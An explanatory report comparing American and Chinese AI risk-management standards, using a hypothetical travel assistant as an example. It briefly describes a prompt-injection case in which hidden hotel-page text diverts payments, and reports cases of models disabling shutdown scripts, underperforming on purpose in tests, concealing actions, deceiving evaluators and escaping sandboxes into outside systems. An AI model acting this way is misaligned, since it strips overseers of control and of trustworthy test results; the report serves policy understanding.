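# AI risk-management standards: what the United States, China and others ask developers to document and test

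## What AI risk-management standards are and who writes them

AI risk-management standards set out how an organisation should find, assess, reduce and track the harm its AI systems could do. Governments publish some of them, and committees of companies, researchers and officials write others, usually with a government agency involved. In the United States the main text is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. China's nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its third version in September 2026 and is accompanied by a growing set of numbered national standards. Neither framework is law, but both countries have related laws.

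### The basic terms

NIST defines "risk" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of NIST slides on the framework, describes risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Under that definition, a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have a similar level of risk, and somebody then has to decide which to deal with first.

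NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI system broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system that produces outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence real or virtual environments. This definition covers a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a chatbot, so much of the AI RMF is not about the large language models that most people now think of as AI.

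A standard is an agreed document that describes how to do something or what a product must achieve. A framework is looser, organising a subject and leaving readers to choose what to apply. A regulation is law, and the state can punish those who break it. In China, some national standards are also legally binding, and the prefix shows which. Standards marked GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommended. The prefix GB/Z marks a technical guiding document, which carries less weight than a recommended standard, at least at first.

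The standards refer repeatedly to developers, who build an AI model or a product on top of one, and deployers, who put it to use for customers or their own staff. NIST uses a broader term, "AI actors", which it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for anyone with an active part in the life of a system. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's TC260, distinguishes between developers of models and algorithms, service providers, and users, and calls for clear safety responsibilities for each.

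The most important distinction for this report is between process standards and performance standards. A process standard sets out steps without fixing the result. For example, under the first entry in the AI RMF, as Saxton (2026) paraphrases it in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, an organisation should understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI. A company that lists these requirements and keeps the list current has done what NIST suggests, regardless of the quality of its product. A performance standard fixes a result that an outsider can measure. For example, one proposal before a Chinese committee in 2026 would have companies let users refuse the use of their data for training in four clicks or fewer, which an inspector can count.

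A process standard can serve both a hospital and a games studio because each sets its own limits, but an organization can complete the paperwork carefully and still have a harmful system. A performance standard is easier to check, but it covers only what its writers thought to measure, and its numerical limits may be outdated within a year because AI changes so quickly. The AI RMF is almost entirely a process standard, while China uses both types.

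### The US framework

Congress called for the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) records that the agency asked the public for information in July 2021, published a concept paper that December and two full drafts in 2022, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the overview in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The AI RMF sets no pass marks, perhaps because so many organisations would have struggled to agree on a maximum error rate for every kind of AI.

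The document has two parts. In Part 1 NIST discusses how to think about AI risk and describes what makes a system trustworthy: it should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. Part 2, which NIST calls the Core, holds the practical matter, in four functions:

- **Govern** concerns the organisation as a whole: its policies, its culture and who answers for what.
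- **Map** means describing a system's purpose and setting, and working out what could go wrong there.
- **Measure** means analysing and testing for those risks.
- **Manage** means ranking the risks and acting on them.

NIST intends Govern to run through every stage of an organisation's work, while the other three functions can apply to a particular system at a particular point in its life. NIST warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed sequence. If a test gives a team reason to revisit its description of the system, it should do so.

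The AI RMF divides each function into categories, and each category into subcategories. An anonymous web summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Saxton also counted 72 subcategories when he matched them one by one with a set of company controls. People work with the AI RMF at the subcategory level, since an entry such as "Govern 1.1" is short enough to assign to a named employee.

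The short text of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) can leave an employee unsure what to do, so NIST wrote a companion, the Playbook, which suggests ways to carry out each subcategory. The first complete version appeared on 30 March 2023. Like the AI RMF, the Playbook is voluntary, and an organisation can follow a few of its suggestions and ignore the rest.

A text written for every sector gives little detail about any one of them, so NIST also writes Profiles, which apply the AI RMF's functions, categories and subcategories to one setting or technology. The most important so far is the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024, which lists twelve risks that generative systems create or worsen and proposes actions against them. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another Profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST writes profiles of its other frameworks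 too. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a 2025 draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, belongs to the separate Cybersecurity Framework, and following it does not mean a company has followed the AI RMF.

#### Where the revision stands

NIST has published only version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, though several websites wrongly describe a published version 2.0. The main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, has a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", but lists no draft of the new text or date for one.

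Part of the revision is political. On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is hard to tell how much will change without a draft. The four functions do not depend on any of those subjects, but fairness is one of the characteristics of a trustworthy system in Part 1, and NIST's executive summary still names sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI. NIST could satisfy the instruction by deleting a few words or by rewriting whole passages. The same question applies even more to the Generative AI Profile, whose twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental impacts and information integrity, though NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only the AI RMF.

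NIST has meanwhile published three other drafts, which may be one source of the confusion about version 2.0, but none of them revises the AI RMF. In July 2026 it released a "zero draft" of guidance and templates for public documentation of AI systems, which it hopes will give standards bodies a head start. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced the second draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment of an AI system. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) On 24 November NIST published the third, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from using AI.

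The "SI" in that last title stands for "Super Intelligence". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and policy documents. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order gives the new phrase the existing legal definition of "artificial intelligence", so the scope is unchanged. The new phrase does make documents harder to find. NIST's AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September 2026 but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its original name. The revised framework may well be published under a different one.

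### The Chinese system

Technical committees under the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) write China's AI standards, and ministries and regulators steer their work. The most important regulator for these standards is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and wrote the country's binding rules on generative AI. It usually works with SAC/TC260 (TC260), the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards.

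The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators choose one or the other. TC260's framework uses "AI safety" in its official English title, while the committee's group for the same subject appears in English as "AI Security". The difference in wording does not imply two separate programmes.

TC260 had published more than 400 national standards by April 2026, with over 80 more in preparation, according to *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, which follows Chinese standards for European bodies. Most of these standards concern cybersecurity and data in general. TC260 set up Working Group 9, which is dedicated to AI, at its meeting in Zhuhai between 31 March and 3 April 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs the group. Its 89 members include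 the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, so foreign companies can take part in the drafting, though SESEC's account does not show how much influence they have.

At its first meeting, the group discussed eight new proposals and five standards already in progress. Two of these would be mandatory. One would cover "anthropomorphic" services, meaning AI that imitates a human companion or conversation partner, and the group's leaders expect it to be approved for publication in April 2027. The other would set basic security requirements for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by using tools, accounts or other software. CAC proposed it, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting. Some of those involved object that the definition of an agent is not yet settled and that binding rules this early could hold back the technology.

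CAC issued binding measures on anthropomorphic services in April 2026, and TC260 is drafting a mandatory standard to go with them. When the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had described CAC as in no hurry to issue new binding law and preferring to exert influence through TC260's yearly guidance. That was a reasonable reading at the time.

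#### The separate AI subcommittee

Like TC260, SAC/TC28/SC42 writes AI standards for China. It is a subcommittee of the national committee for information technology, deals only with AI, and mirrors the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), the subcommittee's main guiding document is a 2024 plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its work is correspondingly industrial, covering chips, data quality, protocols for communication between agents, and grades of "intelligence" for phones and televisions.

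The subcommittee also works on risk. GB/T 46347-2025, which came out in October 2025, is a recommended standard for assessing how capable an organisation is of managing AI risk. It takes its description of the process from the international guidance ISO/IEC 23894 and adds its own grading model, with a quantitative method for assigning a level to a product. The subcommittee also produced the first three parts of GB/T 45288, on large models, which cover general requirements, testing, and the maturity of a provider's service. It is working on several GB/Z guiding documents too, and experts at the meeting told SESEC that some of these may later become recommended or even mandatory standards.

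The two committees' work overlaps. TC260 focuses on security and content, and SC42 on industry and product quality, but both publish material on how to grade AI risk. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs both secretariats, which should help with coordination, though companies still have to read two sets of documents.

#### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has issued its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's cybersecurity awareness week. Version 1.0, published on 9 September 2024, sorted risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and the wider effects on society, and offered general countermeasures for each. Geopolitechs likened it to a declaration, and version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, to an instruction manual. That comparison slightly overstates how detailed version 2.0 is, but the newer version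 is more practical. It has more than thirty measures for research, deployment, operation and use, including a way to roll a model back to an earlier version and a check of third-party tools for weaknesses.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), stresses that TC260 kept the sequence of classifying risks, addressing them with technical measures and then governing them more broadly, while updating each step. CAC guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped write the text. In the preface, TC260 says it revised the framework again so soon because AI has moved from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". Version 3.0 accordingly includes a risk-management framework for agents, the longest of its three appendices. The other two cover risk grading and principles for trustworthy AI.

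TC260's Framework 3.0 differs from NIST's AI RMF in two ways. Both address organisations that build or use AI, but Framework 3.0 also has a chapter on what the state should do, which includes "sandboxes" where companies can try out new products under supervision. TC260 also rewrites its framework every year, while NIST has kept version 1.0 in place for nearly four years and added Profiles around it. NIST's approach gives companies a stable text to build procedures on, but the core document predates almost everything people now do with agents.

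### The main documents

| Document | Author | Date | Legal status | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | NIST | January 2023, under revision | Voluntary | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI |
| Generative AI Profile | NIST | July 2024 | Voluntary | The same, for generative AI |
| Critical infrastructure Profile | NIST | Concept note, April 2026 | Voluntary once finished | Operators of critical infrastructure |
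| TEVV-Athlon Framework | NIST | Draft, 2026 | Draft guidance | Organisations that evaluate AI systems |
| Framework 3.0 | TC260, under CAC guidance | September 2026 | Non-binding guidance | Developers, service providers, users and public authorities |
| GB/T 46347-2025 | SAC/TC28/SC42 | October 2025 | Recommended standard | Developers and users of AI products, and outside assessors |
| GB/T 45288, parts 1 to 3 | SAC/TC28/SC42 | 2025 | Recommended standards | Developers and providers of large models |
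| Basic security requirements for agent applications | TC260, on CAC's proposal | In drafting, 2026 | Mandatory once in force | Manufacturers, developers and operators |

### An example: the travel assistant

These documents are easier to follow with an example, such as a hypothetical company that offers the same travel assistant in the United States and China. Users can ask the assistant whether a connection in Frankfurt is long enough or which season is driest in Yunnan. They can also tell it to book a flight and hotel, which it pays for with a stored card. The company built the assistant and runs it for the public, so it is both developer and deployer. If it licenses the underlying language model from another firm, that firm is also a developer and will have some of the information the company needs.

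The company could apply the four functions to its American business roughly as follows. Under Govern, it decides who may approve the payment feature and who can switch it off. Under Map, it records who will use the assistant and what might go wrong, from a bad answer about visas to hidden text on a hotel page that tricks the assistant into paying a stranger. Under Measure, it tests how often these problems occur, and under Manage, it decides which to fix, limit or accept. NIST does not set an acceptable rate of wrong bookings.

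In China, the question-and-answer service already falls under CAC's rules on generative AI, and Framework 3.0 adds voluntary guidance. The company's obligations could change most for the booking feature, because the planned mandatory standard would cover phone and cloud applications that use tools to carry out what a user wants. An assistant that buys plane tickets closely fits that description.

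## Listing the risks a system could pose

The company with the travel assistant needs to list the risks before it can test for them. It could start with the assistant and work out whom it might hurt, which is the purpose of NIST's Map function. It could also take an existing list and remove the risks that do not apply. Chinese standards rely mostly on ready-made lists, and NIST published one of its own for generative AI in 2024.

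### Mapping a system under the AI RMF

Map has five categories, with 18 subcategories between them. Under Map 1, which covers context, the team records what the system is for, who will use it and where, which laws and customs apply, and how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. The statement of purpose matters because "answers questions about travel" leads to a much shorter list of risks than "answers questions about travel and spends the user's money". Map 1 also covers who should take part, because NIST holds that finding risks takes a broad set of perspectives. For the travel assistant, that might mean including someone who has worked on a hotel's front desk as well as the engineers.

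In Map 2 the team describes the kind of system it has, such as a classifier, a recommender or a generative model, and the system's knowledge limits. For example, the training data for the assistant's language model may include visa rules that have since changed. The team should also note how people will use and supervise the output, including that a traveller reading an answer at the check-in desk has no time to verify it.

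In Map 3, the team compares the system's capabilities, benefits and costs with a suitable benchmark. For the assistant, the benchmark could be an ordinary booking site or a human travel agent. Costs include the non-financial consequences of errors, such as a missed funeral. The team then narrows the system's scope and decides how people will oversee it. At this point, the company might well decide that the assistant should not answer visa questions.

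Map 4 extends the list of risks to the system's components, including software and data from other firms. The travel company licenses its language model, takes room prices from a hotel database and sends payments through a processor. Each of these can fail or bring legal trouble, for example if the model reproduces someone's copyrighted guidebook. These risks are often the hardest for a small deployer to list, because it may know little about how its supplier trained the model.

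The team waits until Map 5 to set out in full the likely harms to individuals, groups, organisations and society. It estimates how probable and how large each harm is, drawing on earlier uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the team. People who don't use the system can also be harmed. For example, if the assistant books ten rooms to keep its options open and then cancels nine, the harm falls on a hotel owner.

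NIST expects the organisation to know enough by the end of Map to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The company could drop the payment feature at that point, before spending anything on tests.

### NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

A team that does not know where to begin can use the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in Part 1 of the AI RMF as prompts, since a risk is often a system's failure to meet one of them.

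- **Valid and reliable**: the system does what its makers intended and keeps doing it under the expected conditions. NIST treats this as the foundation for the other six.
- **Safe**: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient**: it withstands attacks and unexpected changes, and recovers if something does go wrong.
- **Accountable and transparent**: people can get information about the system and its output, and somebody answers for the results. NIST ties this one to all the others.
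- **Explainable and interpretable**: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for their purpose.
- **Privacy-enhanced**: it protects people's identity and their control over information about themselves.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed**: NIST distinguishes bias built into institutions, bias from data and computation, and bias in human thinking, and notes that all of these can occur without any intent to discriminate.

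These characteristics can conflict. A full log of every conversation would help the travel company explain a disputed payment, but it would also hold a lot of private information. NIST leaves the organisation to decide how to balance them.

### The twelve risks of generative AI

The Generative AI Profile is much more concrete. NIST lists the twelve risks alphabetically, so their order is no guide to their importance:

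1. **CBRN information or capabilities**: easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation**: confident statements that are false, which most people call hallucination.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content**: this includes incitement and advice on self-harm.
4. **Data privacy**: leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about a person from scattered clues.
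5. **Environmental impacts**: mainly the energy and other resources that training and running models consume.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization**: unfair treatment of groups, and output that becomes too uniform.
7. **Human-AI configuration**: people trusting a system too much, wrongly avoiding it, or becoming emotionally attached to it.
8. **Information integrity**: large-scale misinformation and disinformation.
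9. **Information security**: help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
10. **Intellectual property**: copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content**: this includes sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent.
12. **Value chain and component integration**: parts from other suppliers that nobody has vetted or can trace.

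Most of these entries apply to the travel assistant in some form, though a few, such as weapons knowledge, mainly concern the firm that supplies the language model.

NIST's list has twelve risks, all supported by evidence that existed in mid-2024. NIST deliberately left out speculative risks that more advanced systems might pose. That rule was defensible for a document aimed at ordinary companies, but as a result no entry covers a model that acts against its operators' wishes.

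### The three classes in Framework 3.0

Framework 3.0 sorts risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its application, or its wider effects on society. For the last class, the contents page of the English translation uses "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another, although the Chinese term is the same.

#### Risks inherent in the technology

The inherent class has 17 entries in four groups. The group on models includes hallucination and unreliable safeguards, and on safeguards TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. A closed model's maker designs the safeguards alone, so outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Anyone who downloads an open model may be able to remove its safeguards, and the maker cannot repair every copy. The criticism of closed models is fair, but it also suits Chinese developers, who have promoted open-weight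 models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

The next group, on algorithms, covers poor explainability, bias, and performance that breaks down in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. The data group is the longest, with seven entries, including training data of unknown origin, leaks of personal information from a model, data poisoning, and too much synthetic data. Attackers can poison a system by tampering with its training data, or later with the web pages and memory it draws on. A model that learns from too much synthetic data, meaning data generated by another model, can become worse at handling rare cases and amplify old errors.

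The last group covers computing facilities and the surrounding software. A flaw in a chip or scheduling platform could let an intruder steal a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The group also includes the risk that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software, tools and services.

#### Risks in application, and wider effects on society

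Application risks depend on how people use the technology and what they connect it to. TC260's entries in this category include agents, robots and the effect of AI on cybersecurity. In version 2.0, it also warned about weapons. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call that entry perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training. TC260 feared that extremists could obtain such knowledge through systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, and proposed excluding sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data.

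The class of wider effects on society includes loss of human control and changes to social structure, culture, ethics and the natural environment. In version 2.0, TC260 predicted a significant decline in demand for traditional labour and worried that reliance on AI would weaken people's ability to learn and create on their own.

Accounts differ on when TC260 introduced the class. Geopolitechs places it in version 1.0, while SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes a first version with only inherent and application risks. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), agrees with SESEC. The most likely explanation is that version 1.0 mentioned some of these subjects without giving them a separate class. It did mention loss of control. According to The Straits Times, TC260 wrote in 2024 that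 it could not rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. In 2025 it added that such an AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

#### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 includes an entry on models whose behaviour departs from what their makers expect. TC260 warns that a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, or get round security measures to finish a task. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry describes cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after an order to shut down by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models trying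 to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems.

TC260 places this entry among the inherent risks of models, next to hallucination, rather than with the distant scenarios in the class on society. A developer therefore has to consider it for the model it is assessing now. A model that hides its abilities from evaluators also makes every other test result harder to trust.

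Version 3.0 gives more space to AI that takes actions. It has four entries on agents, covering their permissions, planning, tools and memory, and four on "embodied" AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot or a vehicle. A robot can misread its surroundings because of a sudden change in light or a deliberately false signal, and then injure someone. A care robot can also foster emotional dependence or overstep a person's physical boundaries. When many machines work together, as in an automated warehouse, one fault can spread through the whole group. Wen calls the added attention to agents and robots a structural shift, because actions that begin in software now have physical results.

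TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks that people carry out using AI from those an AI system starts on its own. In the first kind, people with little skill can now launch a complex attack by asking for it in plain language, and defences built on fixed rules may fail against attacks that adapt. In the second, an agent can form the intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate goal that someone gave it. The second kind is harder for a developer to foresee, because there is no criminal to look for and nothing suspicious in the original instruction.

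### The 31 risks in China's generative AI standard

China's recommended standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has a narrower and more practical list. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which need to register with the authorities. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among its drafters, so some of the companies being assessed helped choose the risks.

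The list is in Appendix A and has five groups:

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
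| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, damage to reputation, misuse of someone's likeness or personal information |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in areas such as medical information and psychological counselling |

The first four groups contain 29 entries, which the standard classes as "illegal and unhealthy information". Providers must screen training data for them. Staff use all 31 entries when they label safety data, and assessors use them when they sample a model's answers, for which the standard sets separate quotas. A developer who follows the standard uses the same list from data collection to release, while NIST leaves it to each company to connect the risks it has mapped to its tests.

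The standard's weakness is that some entries are much vaguer than others. Age discrimination is fairly clear, but "harming the national image" could mean almost anything, so a cautious company may make its model avoid whole subjects. To limit this, providers are supposed to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or plainly invite illegal content and answer all others, but they still have to judge what an official would find obvious.

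### Comparing the lists

| Risk | NIST's Generative AI Profile | TC260's framework | GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Confabulation | Hallucination | Inaccuracy in sensitive services |
| Bias | Harmful bias or homogenization | Algorithmic bias and discrimination | Nine entries on discrimination |
| Data leaks | Data privacy | Leaks of data and personal information | Violations of privacy and of personal information rights |
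| Weapons knowledge | CBRN information | Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles (version 2.0) | No separate entry |
| Cyber misuse | Information security | Spread of attack ability, autonomous attacks | No separate entry |
| Effects on the environment | Environmental impacts | Wider effects on society | None |
| Fewer jobs | None | Wider effects on society (version 2.0) | None |
| Models that deceive evaluators | None | Unexpected model behaviour (version 3.0) | None |
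| Political content | None | Illegal output, within other entries | Subversion, separatism, national image |
| Foreign supply cut-offs | None | Supply-chain security | None |

NIST and TC260 both list false output, bias, data leaks, weapons knowledge and cyber misuse, and a developer could use much the same analysis of these risks for either country. NIST's entry on bias includes output that grows too uniform, while TC260 focuses more on how bias gets in, through a designer's choice of features or through poor training data. GB/T 45654 has the narrowest entry on false output of the three. It covers services where a mistake could do serious damage, though providers have a separate duty to reduce errors in general.

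Political content is the clearest difference. None of NIST's twelve risks concerns subverting the state or harming the nation's image. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the 2024 forerunner of GB/T 45654. It regarded bias, exposure of personal information and copyright infringement as widely recognised risks, but the guidelines on China's political system and history as specific to the country's censored internet. Sheehan and Singer find that the main reason for China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

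NIST and TC260 both list supply-chain risks, but they mean different things by the term. NIST means components that nobody has checked, such as a dataset of doubtful origin. TC260 has a similar entry on faulty components, but its "supply-chain" entry is about another country refusing to sell. That is more a risk to China's AI industry than a harm an AI system could cause, and a developer can do little about it beyond finding a second supplier.

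Changes on the American side may soon reduce the overlap. If NIST extended the White House's deletions on misinformation, diversity and climate change to the Profile, they could affect a quarter of the list. Confabulation would probably stay on it, because it concerns a system's mistakes, regardless of anyone's view of misinformation. The Chinese documents cover false information, bias and environmental effects, so a company that sells in both countries would still have to examine them even if NIST no longer suggested it.

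### Whether fixed lists miss new harms

The usual objection to a fixed list is that its writers can include only the risks they have already thought of. GB/T 45654 is a good test of this objection because nearly all of its 31 entries describe something an inspector could find in text, an image or a recording. That inspector would miss the travel assistant's trouble with hidden text on a hotel page, because everything the assistant writes to the user could be accurate, lawful and polite while the money goes to a stranger. Several groups in the appendix end with a catch-all entry for "other" violations, which helps with new kinds of bad content but not with bad actions.

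TC260 addresses this, at least in its framework, by continuing to revise it. Li Yangchun works at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write version 3.0. He told China Central Television in September 2026 that the framework develops in step with the technology. He isn't a neutral judge, but the framework's revisions give his claim some support. TC260 expanded its treatment of jobs, open models and weapons in 2025, and of agents and robots in 2026. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. By mid-September, version 3.0 described similar behavior by models.

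A two-month gap is impressive for a standards committee, but the timing was lucky. If the break-in had happened in October, developers who relied on the framework might have waited eleven months for the entry. Committees revising a list also tend to add a harm after someone has suffered it. TC260's 2024 warning about AI that acquires outside resources by itself is the best counterexample. It must have looked far-fetched to many readers, but two years later TC260 listed a more modest version among the ordinary risks of models and cited reported cases. That makes NIST's decision to leave speculative risks out of the Profile look worse.

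In principle, open-ended mapping has no such delay. A team that reads incident reports as part of Map 5 could have added the Hugging Face break-in to its list the day after the news came out. But the method depends heavily on who does the mapping. A bank with a security department will think of more risks than a start-up with six employees, and either may be reluctant to write down a risk that would delay a launch. NIST seems to have concluded that developers needed more help, since it followed the general method with a list of twelve risks about eighteen months later.

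It is more sensible to combine a fixed list of risks with an open search for others, and some frontier developers already have a model for this. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation organisation wrote for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It combines four fixed categories of catastrophic risk with a search for additional ones. The fixed categories prevent a developer from quietly leaving out an inconvenient subject, and the search gives it a reason to look beyond them. The travel company would find the risks of false answers, leaked card details and hijacked payments by spending an afternoon with the published lists, but it would probably need the hotel clerk to think of the nine cancelled rooms.

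## Grading the risk and setting limits before testing

Once the travel company has its list of risks, it has to decide how serious each one is and how much of it to accept. It should do this before testing, because a team that first sees the results a week before launch can easily persuade itself that they are acceptable. NIST leaves the limit to the company and focuses on how the company sets it. TC260, by contrast, is developing a common scale that would place each AI application in China at one of five levels.

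### Risk tolerance under the AI RMF

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, but does not prescribe how much risk to accept. An organisation should follow any limit already set by a law, a regulator or a profession, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of its own. NIST also bases its Profiles on the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources, so two banks could follow the same Profile and accept different error rates.

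NIST expects the organisation to document its risk tolerance under one of the Map subcategories. Under Govern, the organisation then uses that tolerance to decide how much risk-management work each system needs. A tool that sorts holiday photos needs less than one that spends a customer's money. Govern also says that staff should have documented roles and lines of communication, so that an engineer at the travel company who thought the payment feature unsafe would know whom to tell. Senior executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

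Under Manage, the organisation first decides whether the system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. It then ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available to deal with them. It plans a response to the highest-ranked risks, for which NIST names four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. The travel company could mitigate the risk of hijacked payments by asking users to confirm each payment, transfer it to an insurer, avoid it by dropping the payment feature, or accept it and refund the victims. It should also document any remaining risk to its users and business customers.

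Ranking the risks takes judgement, as an invented example shows. Suppose the assistant makes 100,000 bookings a month. It gets the date or airport wrong in one booking out of 500, at an average cost of $150, and an attacker hijacks the payment in one out of 50,000, at an average cost of $2,000. The wrong bookings cost $30,000 a month and the hijacked payments $4,000, so the wrong bookings rank well ahead if the company multiplies probability by cost. The company might still deal with the hijacked payments first, because criminals repeat a trick that works, and two cases a month could quickly become two thousand. Either ranking is compatible with the AI RMF.

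NIST comes closest to setting a fixed limit in a passage on unacceptable risk. If serious harm is imminent or already happening, or if there are catastrophic risks, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risks. But the organisation itself judges whether those conditions apply.

### The Chinese grading method

TC260 mentioned risk grading in the first version of its framework but, according to SESEC, did not set out principles for it until version 2.0. In version 3.0, TC260 grades risk by the scenario in which people use a system, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, and matches safeguards to the grade.

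The scenario matters because a chatbot that suggests recipes becomes much riskier when a hospital uses it to plan meals for kidney patients. Intelligence matters because a program that drafts an email can do less damage than one that also sends it. Scale matters because the same mistake does more total harm when it affects 100 million people instead of a thousand.

Version 2.0 has five levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. A company cannot determine its product's level from general principles, so TC260 is writing a national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. It released a draft for comment on 15 July 2026.

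#### The draft standard and its status

The draft is not yet in force. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* lists it as open for consultation until 13 September 2027. China Briefing, a business site connected to the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, gives the same date and suggests the unusually long period means TC260 expects many comments from industry.

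The year may be a mistake. TC260 commonly allows 60 days for comments, and 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft came out. If that is the deadline, the consultation is over and a final version could appear in 2027. If the later date is right, companies probably have until at least 2028. China Briefing expects the final version to be a recommended standard, as is usual for this type.

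Under the draft, as China Briefing summarises it, developers and operators classify an application by its setting (such as finance, healthcare or education), its type of task (generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and how capable and autonomous the system is. Scale, one of the three factors in Framework 3.0, is not on this list, though a large number of users could still raise the grade by making the consequences more severe.

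The grade itself comes from the probability of a risk and the severity of its impact, much like NIST's definition of risk. China Briefing translates the five levels as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. An appendix lists risks in five domains:

- cyber systems
- information
- the physical world
- cognition and derivative risks
- ethics

An application's most serious risk sets its overall grade, so a company cannot offset one serious risk with several small ones. A delivery robot that is harmless in four domains but could badly injure a pedestrian would get the grade for that injury risk. The drawback is that the overall grade does not show how many serious risks there are, so a robot with one major risk gets the same grade as a robot with five.

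#### What a grade leads to

*网络安全标准实践指南* (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026), a practice guide that TC260's secretariat put out for comment in January, uses the same five levels to grade applications. It calls for an assessment of the "security capability maturity" of each organisation that builds, deploys or runs the system. Each organisation's maturity level should be at least as high as the application's grade. A supplier that falls short has to improve or be replaced.

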